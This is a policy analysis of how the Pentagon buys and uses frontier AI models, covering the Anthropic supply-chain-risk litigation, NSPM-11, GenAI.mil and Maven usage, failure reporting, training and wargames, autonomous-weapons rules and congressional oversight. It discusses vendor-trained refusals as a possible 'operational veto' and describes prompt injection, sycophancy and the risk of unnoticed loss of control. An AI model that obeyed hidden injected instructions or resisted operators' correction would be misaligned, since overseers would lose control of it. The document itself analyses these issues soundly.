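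An intermediary cannot do this vetting or speed it up much. It could tell a new lab what evidence to prepare, and remind buyers that a security approval does not measure the quality of a model's answers. Long approval processes favor suppliers that are already approved, so an agency can easily come to depend on one of them.

That dependence can be hard to see because three contractors may sell an agency products that all use the same model, while each program office sees only its own contract. In March 2026, the Pentagon decided to remove Claude and gave its offices 180 days to find and replace it. Trade associations told Judge Lin's court that their members faced a "compliance crisis" over products that already contained Anthropic's technology. A body that had surveyed contractors beforehand could have warned the Pentagon how much work a switch would involve.

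Control over updates depends on where the model runs. A model delivered to the Pentagon's systems stays as it is. Judge Lin accepted unrebutted evidence that Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down. To improve it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the cloud companies and the Pentagon test before the Pentagon approves it. The testers use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with those of earlier models and of people. If a model runs on a lab's own servers, the lab can change it overnight. Buyers should probably ask first whose computers will run the model.

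### What only an official can decide

Only a contracting officer, an official with written authority to commit the government's money, can sign or change an ordinary contract. An agreements officer has the same role in "other transaction" deals. A general's informal promise to a lab does not bind the government until one of these officers puts it in writing. Officials must also decide what the government needs, which bidder wins and whether the price is reasonable.

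An intermediary can draft a requirement, but the agency has to adopt it. The intermediary also has no right to see rival bids, so its comparison of vendors will rest on public information and whatever the labs volunteer. Conflict-of-interest rules generally stop a company from writing a specification and then competing to meet it. The Frontier Security Institute sells no models, which makes such a conflict less likely. But Meta owns part of Scale AI, the institute's planned testing partner, and any rival of Meta would object if Scale AI's tests decided who got a contract.

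Contracting officers have limited freedom too. On January 9, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include "any lawful use" language. After that, an officer could not simply accept a lab's restrictions, even if the officer thought them harmless.

### Two limits on the use of Claude

Hegseth's order came during a negotiation between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In the fall of 2025 they had begun discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

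Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could kill people. His main complaint about surveillance was that AI made new kinds possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". He also said Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei presented the limits as based on knowledge of how the models fail, and said he was not second-guessing the Pentagon's conduct of operations. But Anthropic also held that giving up the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", which is a moral position that testing could not change. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it preferred one.

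Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The Pentagon did object to a supplier setting the limits. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic an "operational veto".

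A serious argument behind that phrase is that a commander planning a raid needs to know beforehand that the software will work, and cannot wait for lawyers to argue about whether the raid falls under a usage policy. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes a version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026). He says a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. Amodei's offer to leave partly answers this objection, but not for a force that already relies on the product.

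On February 24, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation treated Claude as too dangerous to use, while invoking the Act implied that the government could not do without it.

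Anthropic refused on February 26. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then ordered that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designations on March 3. On March 4, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest contract draft.

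### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude risky suppliers of information technology. Only the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, can hear challenges under the newer law, so Anthropic sued both there and in California on March 9. It told the California court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. More than 100 business customers had contacted it, worried about the designation.

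Judge Lin suspended the measures before her in late March. In April, the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation, weighing financial harm to one company against having judges manage military purchasing "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The final rulings also had opposite outcomes.

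| | California district court, August 27 | D.C. Circuit, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code, first passed in 2010–11 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose conduct counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct covered | Sabotage and other covert subversion | Manipulation of a product, whatever the motive |
| Free speech | The government retaliated for public criticism | The government acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
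| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin found that the government had abandoned its main argument. Michael's four-page memo, the only risk analysis behind the designation, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a battle. The government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do so, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was about "trust", and she concluded that the Pentagon had stopped trusting Anthropic because the company criticized it in public. She did not order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and said it was free to choose another supplier.

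In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas started from Anthropic's admission that it trains Claude to refuse certain tasks. Those restrictions had stopped government users more than once. Under the 2018 law, this could count as manipulating a product so as to "deny" its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a report on a small AI news site, quotes the majority's view that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority accepted that the Pentagon controls the copies it has, but reasoned that it could not use systems "trapped in amber" and would need new versions, each shaped by Anthropic.

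The two laws are worded differently, which explains much of the conflict. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Judge Lin's reading of the narrower law. The disagreement about free speech is harder to explain by the wording. Judge Lin was also ruling on the two social media orders, which were far broader and openly hostile, but both courts were reviewing designations that Hegseth made on the same day, based largely on Michael's memo.

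The majority's reading is also hard to confine to Anthropic, because every leading lab trains its models to refuse some requests. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, and the same is true of its competitors' models. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson warned in her dissent that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. She read "manipulate" in light of the surrounding words, such as "sabotage", and thought the law did not cover honest, open enforcement of contract terms. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly faults the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it meant. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range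 of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling creates new uncertainty for contractors. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in court, but the ruling does affect its members.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

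For now, the designation under the 2018 law bars Claude from the Pentagon's information systems and from contractors' work on them. It doesn't stop those contractors from using Claude elsewhere in their business, as JD Supra's *Anthropic's Motion for Stay Regarding FASCSA Designation Denied by DC Circuit* explained in the spring. Judge Lin's ruling removed the wider bans. The Pentagon planned to stop using Anthropic's models for classified work by October. Yet the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began deploying Mythos in April, a month after Hegseth declared the company's products a national security risk.

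### The clauses in Trump's memorandum

Trump signed NSPM-11 on June 5, while both cases were under way. Several of its provisions deal with the problems the dispute had raised. Lawyers at the firm Crowell & Moring expect the memorandum's policies to become contract requirements (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, 2026).

Section 2(c) requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can block or degrade a system on which troops depend, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. By Judge Lin's account, Claude already met most of this standard on the Pentagon's own networks. A lab that runs its model for an agency on the lab's own computers would have to change much more. It might have to keep an old version running or give the government a copy of the model.

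The clause leaves unclear whether a lab has blocked a model's use if it trains the model to refuse certain requests and the Pentagon tests and accepts it. The memorandum's words about government knowledge and approval apply most naturally to modifications, though one could argue that they also cover refusals the government accepted. The D.C. Circuit has since treated trained restrictions as a risk in themselves. An intermediary could explain which refusals a lab can remove and how testers would find the rest, but the government's lawyers would still have to interpret the clause. The clause also does not oblige a lab to sell the next version.

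Section 3(b) requires agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies and subcontractors that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" that conflicts with the memorandum's policies. Agencies can terminate "for convenience", which usually means paying for the work already done, or "for default", which treats the supplier as at fault and can make it liable for the cost of a replacement.

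Crowell & Moring reads this as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The policies in section 2 do not mention usage limits or "all lawful uses", though the reading is natural after the events of February. A lab that openly refuses a term before signing has not disabled anything. However, it is unclear how many refusals would make a pattern, so a cautious lab may avoid refusing terms.

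Agencies can make exceptions for up to a year, including for testing and sharing threat intelligence. The agency head must personally report each exception to two White House advisers within 30 days. The exceptions are sensible because a lab that has fallen out with the Pentagon may still be the first to discover a dangerous capability. But an agency head who makes one has to tell the White House that the agency still needs a company the president has attacked.

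Section 4(a) gave agencies 120 days, until early October, to update their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. Buying from several vendors is the best protection against another forced removal, but it conflicts with section 3(b), because each exclusion leaves fewer vendors to choose from. Having several contracts also does little good if an office has built its prompts, tools and tests around one model. An intermediary could probably help most here by maintaining a common set of unclassified tasks, running every vendor's new model on them, and telling the office what would break if it switched.

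None of these clauses settles the argument about surveillance. Section 2(d) forbids "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", but Anthropic was worried about lawful surveillance. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to civil liberties.

### Could a translator have prevented it?

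Some of the dispute came from a misunderstanding. Judge Lin wrote that the Pentagon's risk assessment rested on "a core misunderstanding about how Anthropic's technology works", which Anthropic could easily have cleared up if anyone had asked. A translator could have explained in one meeting that Anthropic had no switch to turn Claude off in a battle.

But the Pentagon could have learned this from its own people. Its staff tested each version of Claude before approving it, and its security agency had spent 18 months examining the company. Michael's memo did not reflect what they knew, either because the information never reached him or because it made no difference. Judge Lin suspected the latter, and found signs that the stated reasons were a pretext. In court, the government dropped the claim but argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version, which left the two sides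 no closer.

A meeting on December 4, 2025 is a better case for a translator. As Michael recalled it, Anthropic's leaders said that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. Anthropic may well have thought it was being flexible, but Michael heard a requirement to ask a company's permission in the middle of an operation, and his memo recast the offer as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Someone who had served on a warship could have told Anthropic how the offer would sound and suggested agreeing on the exceptions in advance. The Frontier Security Institute, with its former officers, would be well suited to give such advice.

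The dispute over a military operation shows the risk of communicating through intermediaries. An Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in an operation abroad. According to media reports in the court record, the contractor was Palantir and the operation was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. By the time Michael heard about the question, it had become a reason to doubt whether Anthropic would let its software keep working. The record does not show whether the executive was concerned about ethics, the law or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but the designation still went ahead.

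The underlying disagreement was about who sets the limits. Parnell's remark that mass surveillance of Americans "is illegal" shows this fairly clearly. If an agency lawfully bought location data on millions of phones and asked a model to work out who attended which meetings, the Pentagon could call this lawful analysis, while Anthropic would probably call it mass surveillance. A translator could have put that example to both sides in the first week, which would have shown them exactly what they disagreed about and might have saved them months of arguing about a phrase.

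The limit on weapons looks easier to negotiate, because Anthropic's objection was partly about reliability. The contract could have let the ban lapse once a model passed agreed tests, but someone would have had to choose the tests and the passing score. Anthropic would have kept its veto if it made those choices, and leaving them to an outside body would have given that body a veto instead. Hegseth argued that no vendor should "hold any veto power" over his department, and he would probably have objected to a nonprofit holding it too.

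OpenAI's deal suggests that a compromise on the form of safeguards was possible. OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed to a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a leaked memo as "safety theater". If the layer existed, the Pentagon would accept in software some safeguards that it refused as contract terms. That is odd, because its lawyers later persuaded the D.C. Circuit that restrictions built into Claude were a danger.

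The two sides also had plenty of contact. Amodei and Michael exchanged drafts for three months, in emails that Judge Lin found consistently respectful, and by Michael's account they were close to a deal the day after the designation. In late February they needed more time, which only Hegseth or Trump could have given them. An intermediary that translated between the two sides might have kept the accusation of sabotage out of the argument and made an orderly parting more likely, but it could not have decided whether a supplier may refuse uses that the law allows. Congress could resolve part of that question by restricting the analysis of purchased data about Americans, because "all lawful uses" would then no longer include it.

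## Putting models into operational use

An agency whose contract allows "all lawful uses" must still decide which of those uses a model is good enough for. Someone has to choose the tasks, write instructions, train the users, watch for mistakes and report them to the lab. The Pentagon is doing much of this while its staff already use the models every day.

### How widely the military uses AI

The most widely used system is GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025, offering Google's Gemini. It added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). About three million military and civilian workers can use it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*).

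James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, said in September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil and that about half a million used generative AI "pretty much every day" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). At the start of Trump's second term, about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, mostly models built in-house. Staff have also used the portal to create 100,000 agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps by itself. The exact totals are doubtful. Within days of Mazol's remarks, more than 2 million users were reported for a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), so officials must be counting in different ways.

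Most of this is probably office work. The Pentagon introduced the portal on an unclassified network to help with back-office tasks. Mazol said frontier models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks.

The Maven Smart System is used much closer to combat. It grew out of the program that Google employees protested in 2018, and Palantir now builds it. It combines data and intelligence for commanders and speeds up targeting. Mazol said it had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, after the war with Iran began (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The Marine Corps widened its access in October (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). Some of the new users may not use it for targeting, since it now also handles logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards,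 2026).

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's top AI official, said Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of 342 a day. Many teams work at once and planners choose some targets well in advance, but the pace still limits how carefully anyone can check what the software suggests. Stanley's figure does not separate the work of frontier models from that of Maven's older software.

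The military plans more automation. Stanley's office, then called the Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), began a project with Indo-Pacific Command that was to field its first "targeting agents" within a year.

Figures for the intelligence agencies are older. The Associated Press reported in 2024 that thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using Osiris, a CIA tool that summarizes unclassified material. That year the NSA's director said more than 7,000 of the agency's analysts used generative AI. The NSA's reported deployment of Mythos suggests that it has since moved to much stronger models, but it has little reason to publish how many analysts use them.

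### Choosing tasks and writing instructions

A model can draft a delivery schedule for fuel trucks because an officer can check it before the trucks leave. If a model monitors radar for incoming missiles, nobody has time to check its answer, so the agency needs enough test results beforehand to trust it. A summary of overnight intelligence is riskier than it looks because the commander who reads it won't see what the model left out.

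Computing power also limits the choice of model. "AI is getting put into everything. That scares me," Stanley said. His concern is that the Pentagon doesn't have the capacity to run it all, and he wants offices to use models of the right size for each job.

The rules on which tasks AI can be used for are changing. President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and its accompanying framework prohibited some uses and required extra checks for risky ones. President Trump's memorandum, NSPM-11, rescinded both and gave an interagency committee and the White House budget office 90 days to write a new policy. It also holds commanders and agency heads accountable for using AI lawfully. They are the right people to hold accountable, but it is hard for a commander to answer for a model's mistakes without knowing which ones to expect.

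Good instructions can supply some of that knowledge. For example, an analyst may suspect that a convoy belongs to a missile unit while using a model that tends to agree with its user. The analyst needs a procedure more than a long explanation of this tendency from the lab. In one such procedure, the analyst asks the model what the images show before mentioning missiles, then has a colleague ask again in a new session. This takes a few minutes, whereas most analysts would skip a procedure that took an hour.

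The Pentagon has written rules of this kind for some jobs. Its guidance on AI-assisted software development took effect on September 8 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Software is a fairly easy place to start because engineers can run the code and see whether it works.

Instructions for operations, and the doctrine behind them (the military's agreed principles for how to fight), are harder to keep current. Stanley said that when units receive Maven's algorithms, they "reconstruct" the process. Units often find the best uses for a new tool this way, but the people who wrote the instructions may no longer know how units use it.

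### Reporting failures from classified work

In their foreword to *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026), by Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, Jack Shanahan and Philip Reiner write that algorithms fail "exactly where the data is dirtiest", where testing falls short and when the stakes are highest. Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, drew this lesson from leading Project Maven in its early years. In national security work, agencies often cannot show these cases to a lab.

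Suppose an analyst's model counts three reports as separate confirmations of a shipment of missile parts, when all three repeat the same informant. The reports are secret, but the mistake doesn't depend on their subject. A colleague can invent three news stories about a port strike that all quote one fictional official, then ask the model how many sources confirm the strike. If it again counts three, the agency can send the lab the invented stories, along with the model's version and settings. The lab can then look for the cause, and the agency can test the next version on the real reports.

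This method fails if the model handles the invented stories correctly, perhaps because its errors came from bad translation or heavy use of code names in the real reports. Someone from the lab would then need a clearance to look at the originals. A large collection of invented cases could also become sensitive, because it would show an enemy how to confuse a military model.

An intermediary could help without holding any secrets by keeping a small library of invented cases, running them on every new model and telling agencies which faults remained. Analysts would still have to report the failures first, and an analyst with a deadline may correct a faulty summary without reporting it.

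Deciding what is secret also takes time. In October, the Pentagon launched a pilot program that will use AI to manage classification, and a memo on the program blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If the pilot works, agencies could clear examples for release to labs more quickly.

A failure report also has to reach someone who can act on it. In late November, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven program, according to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026). Stanley's office had become the Super Intelligence Office after Trump ordered agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence", and its redesigned website named only two officials. An unnamed source told Vincent that Colonel Molly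 Solsbury was no longer Maven's program director and that several other senior jobs were vacant. A lab engineer with a warning about a model might struggle to find the right office, though military users presumably still can.

### Engineers, liaison staff and reserves

Written reports leave out a lot, so some companies place engineers with the people who use their software. Palantir built much of its government business this way. OpenAI said that under its February 2026 deal for classified networks, cleared engineers would work with the government and cleared safety researchers would stay involved. An engineer working alongside analysts may notice that they paste only the first page of each document into the model, which they might not think to mention in a fault report. But the engineer works for the supplier, and may be slow to suggest that a competitor's model or a simpler tool, such as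 a spreadsheet, would do the job better.

The Pentagon has its own team for similar work, the GenAI.mil Task Force. It has been streamlining tasks for units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, according to *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026). The task force has no model to sell, but its mission is to speed up the adoption of AI, so it isn't a neutral judge of whether a unit needs AI.

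Cleared liaison staff can help with more problems than an engineer who sits with one unit. A liaison hears about a classified problem, works out which part of it is technical, and asks the right person at the lab an unclassified question. The liaison has to word the question carefully, because asking in detail how a model handles one dialect could reveal whose messages the agency is reading.

Reserves bring in people who keep their outside jobs. In June 2025 the Army commissioned four technology executives, including Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Andrew Bosworth of Meta, as part-time lieutenant colonels in a new unit called Detachment 201. Executives can give senior officers good advice about technology, but their employers want the Pentagon's business, and they are unlikely to be the people on call to diagnose a faulty model.

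Section 5(b) of NSPM-11 aims at a broader pool of outside experts, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes the memorandum as "establishing" the reserve, but the text only gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" one. A few planning meetings would satisfy that requirement. The deadline passed on October 3, and it is unclear whether anyone has joined.

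*Building AI Surge Capacity*, from the Institute for Law & AI, had already examined in detail how such a reserve might work. It focused on crises in which the government needs outside specialists within days, such as a model spreading across networks or a hidden flaw in software that runs a power grid. Even the faster hiring methods usually take three to six months, and a top-secret clearance with access to the most sensitive intelligence can take from six months to more than a year. Each of the three most promising hiring routes has a serious drawback.

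| Route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The lending organization can share the cost | Excludes for-profit companies, including the labs |
| Appointment as an expert or consultant | Open to people from private companies | They may not do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A, which bypasses the usual competitive hiring | Allows a wider range of work | No cost sharing, so the pay may be far below a lab's |

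A reserve would avoid the delay by vetting people in advance. In the institute's design, members would hold clearances, train together and have job protections similar to those of military reservists. The government would call them up for short periods. The institute thinks this is the only one of its six recommendations that might be enough on its own.

It would not remove every obstacle. Many lab employees own stock that could create a conflict of interest, and most would not sell it for a few weeks of government work. Labs may also refuse to release their best people in an emergency that threatens their own systems. Non-citizens, who make up a significant share of the country's AI experts, could not get the necessary clearances.

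The institute suggested placing the reserve in the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security or NIST. Trump chose the personnel office to lead it, in coordination with Homeland Security. The personnel office knows the hiring rules that cause much of the delay, but it doesn't run emergency operations. An emergency reserve would also do little for the analyst whose model miscounts its sources on an ordinary day. Agencies need permanent staff or a standing contract for routine problems like that.

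### Courses and wargames

Most users will never meet a lab engineer, so they will depend on training. Section 5(c) of the memorandum directed the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to develop and implement the AI curriculum, also by October 3. The curriculum must cover the models' abilities and limits and the rules for using them. The memorandum doesn't require either office to publish it, and it is unclear how much progress they have made.

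One hour of training for each of GenAI.mil's 1.7 million users would add up to about 850 years of full-time work. The week-long course that the Frontier Security Institute planned could reach only a tiny fraction of them, so it would do more good by training instructors or the officials who write the rules.

Instructors could give trainees 20 model answers, four of them wrong, and count how many errors they catch. This would probably work better than a lecture on sycophancy, which may not change how anyone works. Instructors could repeat the exercise with each new model, because stronger models make fewer mistakes and the remaining ones can be harder to spot.

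Wargames test how a whole staff behaves under pressure. Players take the roles of commanders and officials in an invented crisis, and a control team decides what happens after each move. To study a frontier model, the organizers could run the same crisis with several teams, giving the model to only some of them. Halfway through, the model would produce a highly confident report that an enemy submarine had left port, although a raw report in the file showed that it had not. The organizers would then see whether anyone checked the claim and whether the mistake reached the commander.

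Max Lamparth and colleagues at Stanford ran a wargame about a fictional US–China crisis with teams of national security experts, 214 people in all, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but differed in important details, and the simulated players agreed with one another far too readily. The experiment used models from 2024 or earlier, so its results may not hold for today's models. The method still works, so an intermediary could repeat the game with each major model release.

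A wargame can expose a bad procedure, but not how often it would fail in a war. A dozen teams is a small sample, and players take risks they might avoid if lives were at stake. The designers also decide how the simulated enemy reacts. If they are wrong about China, both the people and the models will learn the wrong responses.

### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Most such weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. The directive also requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized this phrase because the directive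 doesn't explain what level is appropriate or who decides.

The directive's definition of autonomous weapons leaves out much of what frontier models might do. If a model recommends a target and an officer approves the strike, the weapon does not count as autonomous, even if the officer has only seconds to review the recommendation. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds that people still disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means, and argues for updating the definitions instead of replacing them.

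NSPM-11 required the Secretary of War to update the directive within 90 days, by September 3, and to review it every year. As of early December, there was no public sign of the update. The delay matters for labs as well as the military, because the update must fit the memorandum's policy that AI systems be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Engineers and commanders could easily disagree about what "steerable" and "controllable" mean.

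Under the White House definition, a system is steerable if people can shape its "internal behavior" so that it pursues the objectives they set. To an engineer, this means training a model, giving it standing instructions or adjusting its internal workings so that it reliably behaves as intended. CNAS's *Off Target* (2026) covers alignment research, whose central aim is also to make models pursue the right objectives. A commander is more likely to ask whether the system will obey a new order halfway through a mission. A model could do well on the engineer's tests and still keep following its original plan after receiving a new order.

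A system is controllable if people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". An engineer might provide detailed logs and fix any fault in the next version, while a commander would expect to be able to stop the system before it fired. Both could claim to meet the definition, because it sets no time limit for corrective action.

The two qualities can also conflict with security. A model that readily accepts new instructions may accept one that an enemy has hidden in a document it reads. This attack, called prompt injection, is comparable to a forged order. To resist it, the system has to distinguish who is authorized to instruct it.

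A translator could turn the words into a test. For example, the test might require an operator with ordinary training to stop the system within ten seconds over a weak radio link. The two sides would also have to agree on the number of trials. If a system passes all n trials, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. After 30 perfect trials, the true rate could still be nearly 10 percent, and ruling out anything above 1 percent takes about 300. A lab might think 30 trials are enough for a demonstration, but a commander responsible for nearby civilians would probably want 300. The Pentagon, not the translator, should make that choice.

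### What practitioners think

The best recent evidence of what national security professionals think about AI is a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that Reiner runs. Shanahan and Reiner wrote the foreword, and the Future of Life Institute supported the survey. According to Cybersecurity Dive, 111 people took part between late April and mid-July 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), they included former under secretaries and retired generals and admirals, and they answered 70 questions. The questions covered risks and opportunities, when much more advanced AI might arrive, military uses and red lines, intelligence analysis, and policy.

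Respondents said how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and how much risk they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. The main result is that a majority put the likelihood at or above the level they would accept. That majority would include anyone who gave the same figure for both. Respondents also leaned toward caution over speed and would not give priority to building general-purpose, highly autonomous systems.

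These 111 people were not a random sample. A larger sample doesn't correct for who agrees to answer, although the foreword presents the sample size as a guard against bias. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns on this subject and is best known for a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Some people answered around the time of the June shutdown of Anthropic's models, which may have influenced their views. The survey is better evidence of what worries experienced officials than of how common each worry is.

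Several of those worries concern operations. Respondents named speed and legal frameworks as the biggest obstacles to dealing with AI threats. They agreed that the government lacks its own dedicated capacity to test AI systems, and so cannot verify what labs claim about them. They disagreed about whether anyone would notice a loss of control over an advanced system before it mattered. This disagreement casts doubt on the memorandum's definition of controllability, which assumes that someone monitoring a system will see when to act.

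Respondents also feared that relying on the industry's experts could let companies shape the rules meant to govern them. Lab engineers working on site and reservists from AI companies would increase that reliance, though they would also help the people using the models.

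## Informing Congress

Congress depends on outside experts even more than the Pentagon does, and for different questions. An analyst wants to know whether a model will miss an important report, while a legislator has to decide whether to fund a testing office, what the law should require of labs, and whether an agency's secret use of AI is lawful and works.

### What Congress decides

Congress funds programs in two steps. An authorization act sets up a program and usually caps its budget, and a separate appropriations act provides the money. CAISI could therefore receive only $10 million a year even if Obernolte's bill authorized $20 million.

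Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the annual defense authorization act. The act passes nearly every year, so it can carry provisions that would fail on their own. But the December 2025 act runs to 1,259 pages, and few members have probably studied the parts on AI. One of those parts set up a committee of senior Pentagon officials to write policy on evaluating and governing advanced AI, according to LawAI. Harper (2025) reported that the committee must send its findings to the congressional defense committees by January 31, 2027.

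Congress gets much of its information from required reports and briefings. A House Armed Services Committee draft of the next defense act includes a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities in the Pentagon. A committee list of amendments adds a briefing, requested by Representative Richard McCormick, on the Pentagon's use of open-weight models. The weakness of this method is that the Pentagon describes its own performance, and a legislator without technical help may not notice what it left out.

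Keeping Congress informed about classified programs is harder still. The intelligence and defense committees oversee these programs, whose budgets are mostly in secret annexes. Members of Congress don't need clearances, but their staff do, and House members' personal aides have generally been unable to access the most sensitive intelligence. A representative could be briefed on an NSA screening model with no aide present who knows to ask about false alarms. Guariglia (2026) objected, in a statement for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that secrecy keeps lawmakers from knowing when generative models make mistakes. His group opposes any use of such models for mass surveillance, but the objection also applies to uses it might accept.

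### Where lawmakers get technical advice

| Source | Who pays | What it offers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee staff | Congress | Draft bills and question officials; some hold high clearances | Few have worked in AI, and many soon leave |
| Congressional Research Service | Congress | Neutral explanations; confidential answers to members | Makes no recommendations and tests no models |
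| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Audits, with a legal right to agency records | Often takes a year or more |
| Fellows | Foundations, scientific societies, companies | Technical staff at little or no cost to the office | Usually stay a year or two; funders may have an interest |
| Think tanks | Foundations, companies, governments | Reports, testimony, exercises | Rely on donors and mostly public information |
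| Labs | The labs | First-hand knowledge of the models | Sell to the government and want favorable laws |

The Congressional Research Service is the quickest of the public sources. It typically produces short briefs such as *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), which summarizes selected provisions and lists issues Congress may want to consider. A staffer can read such a brief before a hearing, but it doesn't assess the quality of a lab's test results.

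Congress mostly asks the labs themselves for information about frontier AI. In March 2026, members of the House Homeland Security Committee from both parties met behind closed doors with Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, according to the newsletter *AI+ Government* from Axios. In April, OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the committee's staff on models with advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026) called this one of the first such briefings, although Anthropic was already holding back its Mythos model. Also in March, six senators wrote to six Pentagon suppliers (xAI, OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Amazon's cloud business and Microsoft) to ask how the department, which Congress oversees, could use their models, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

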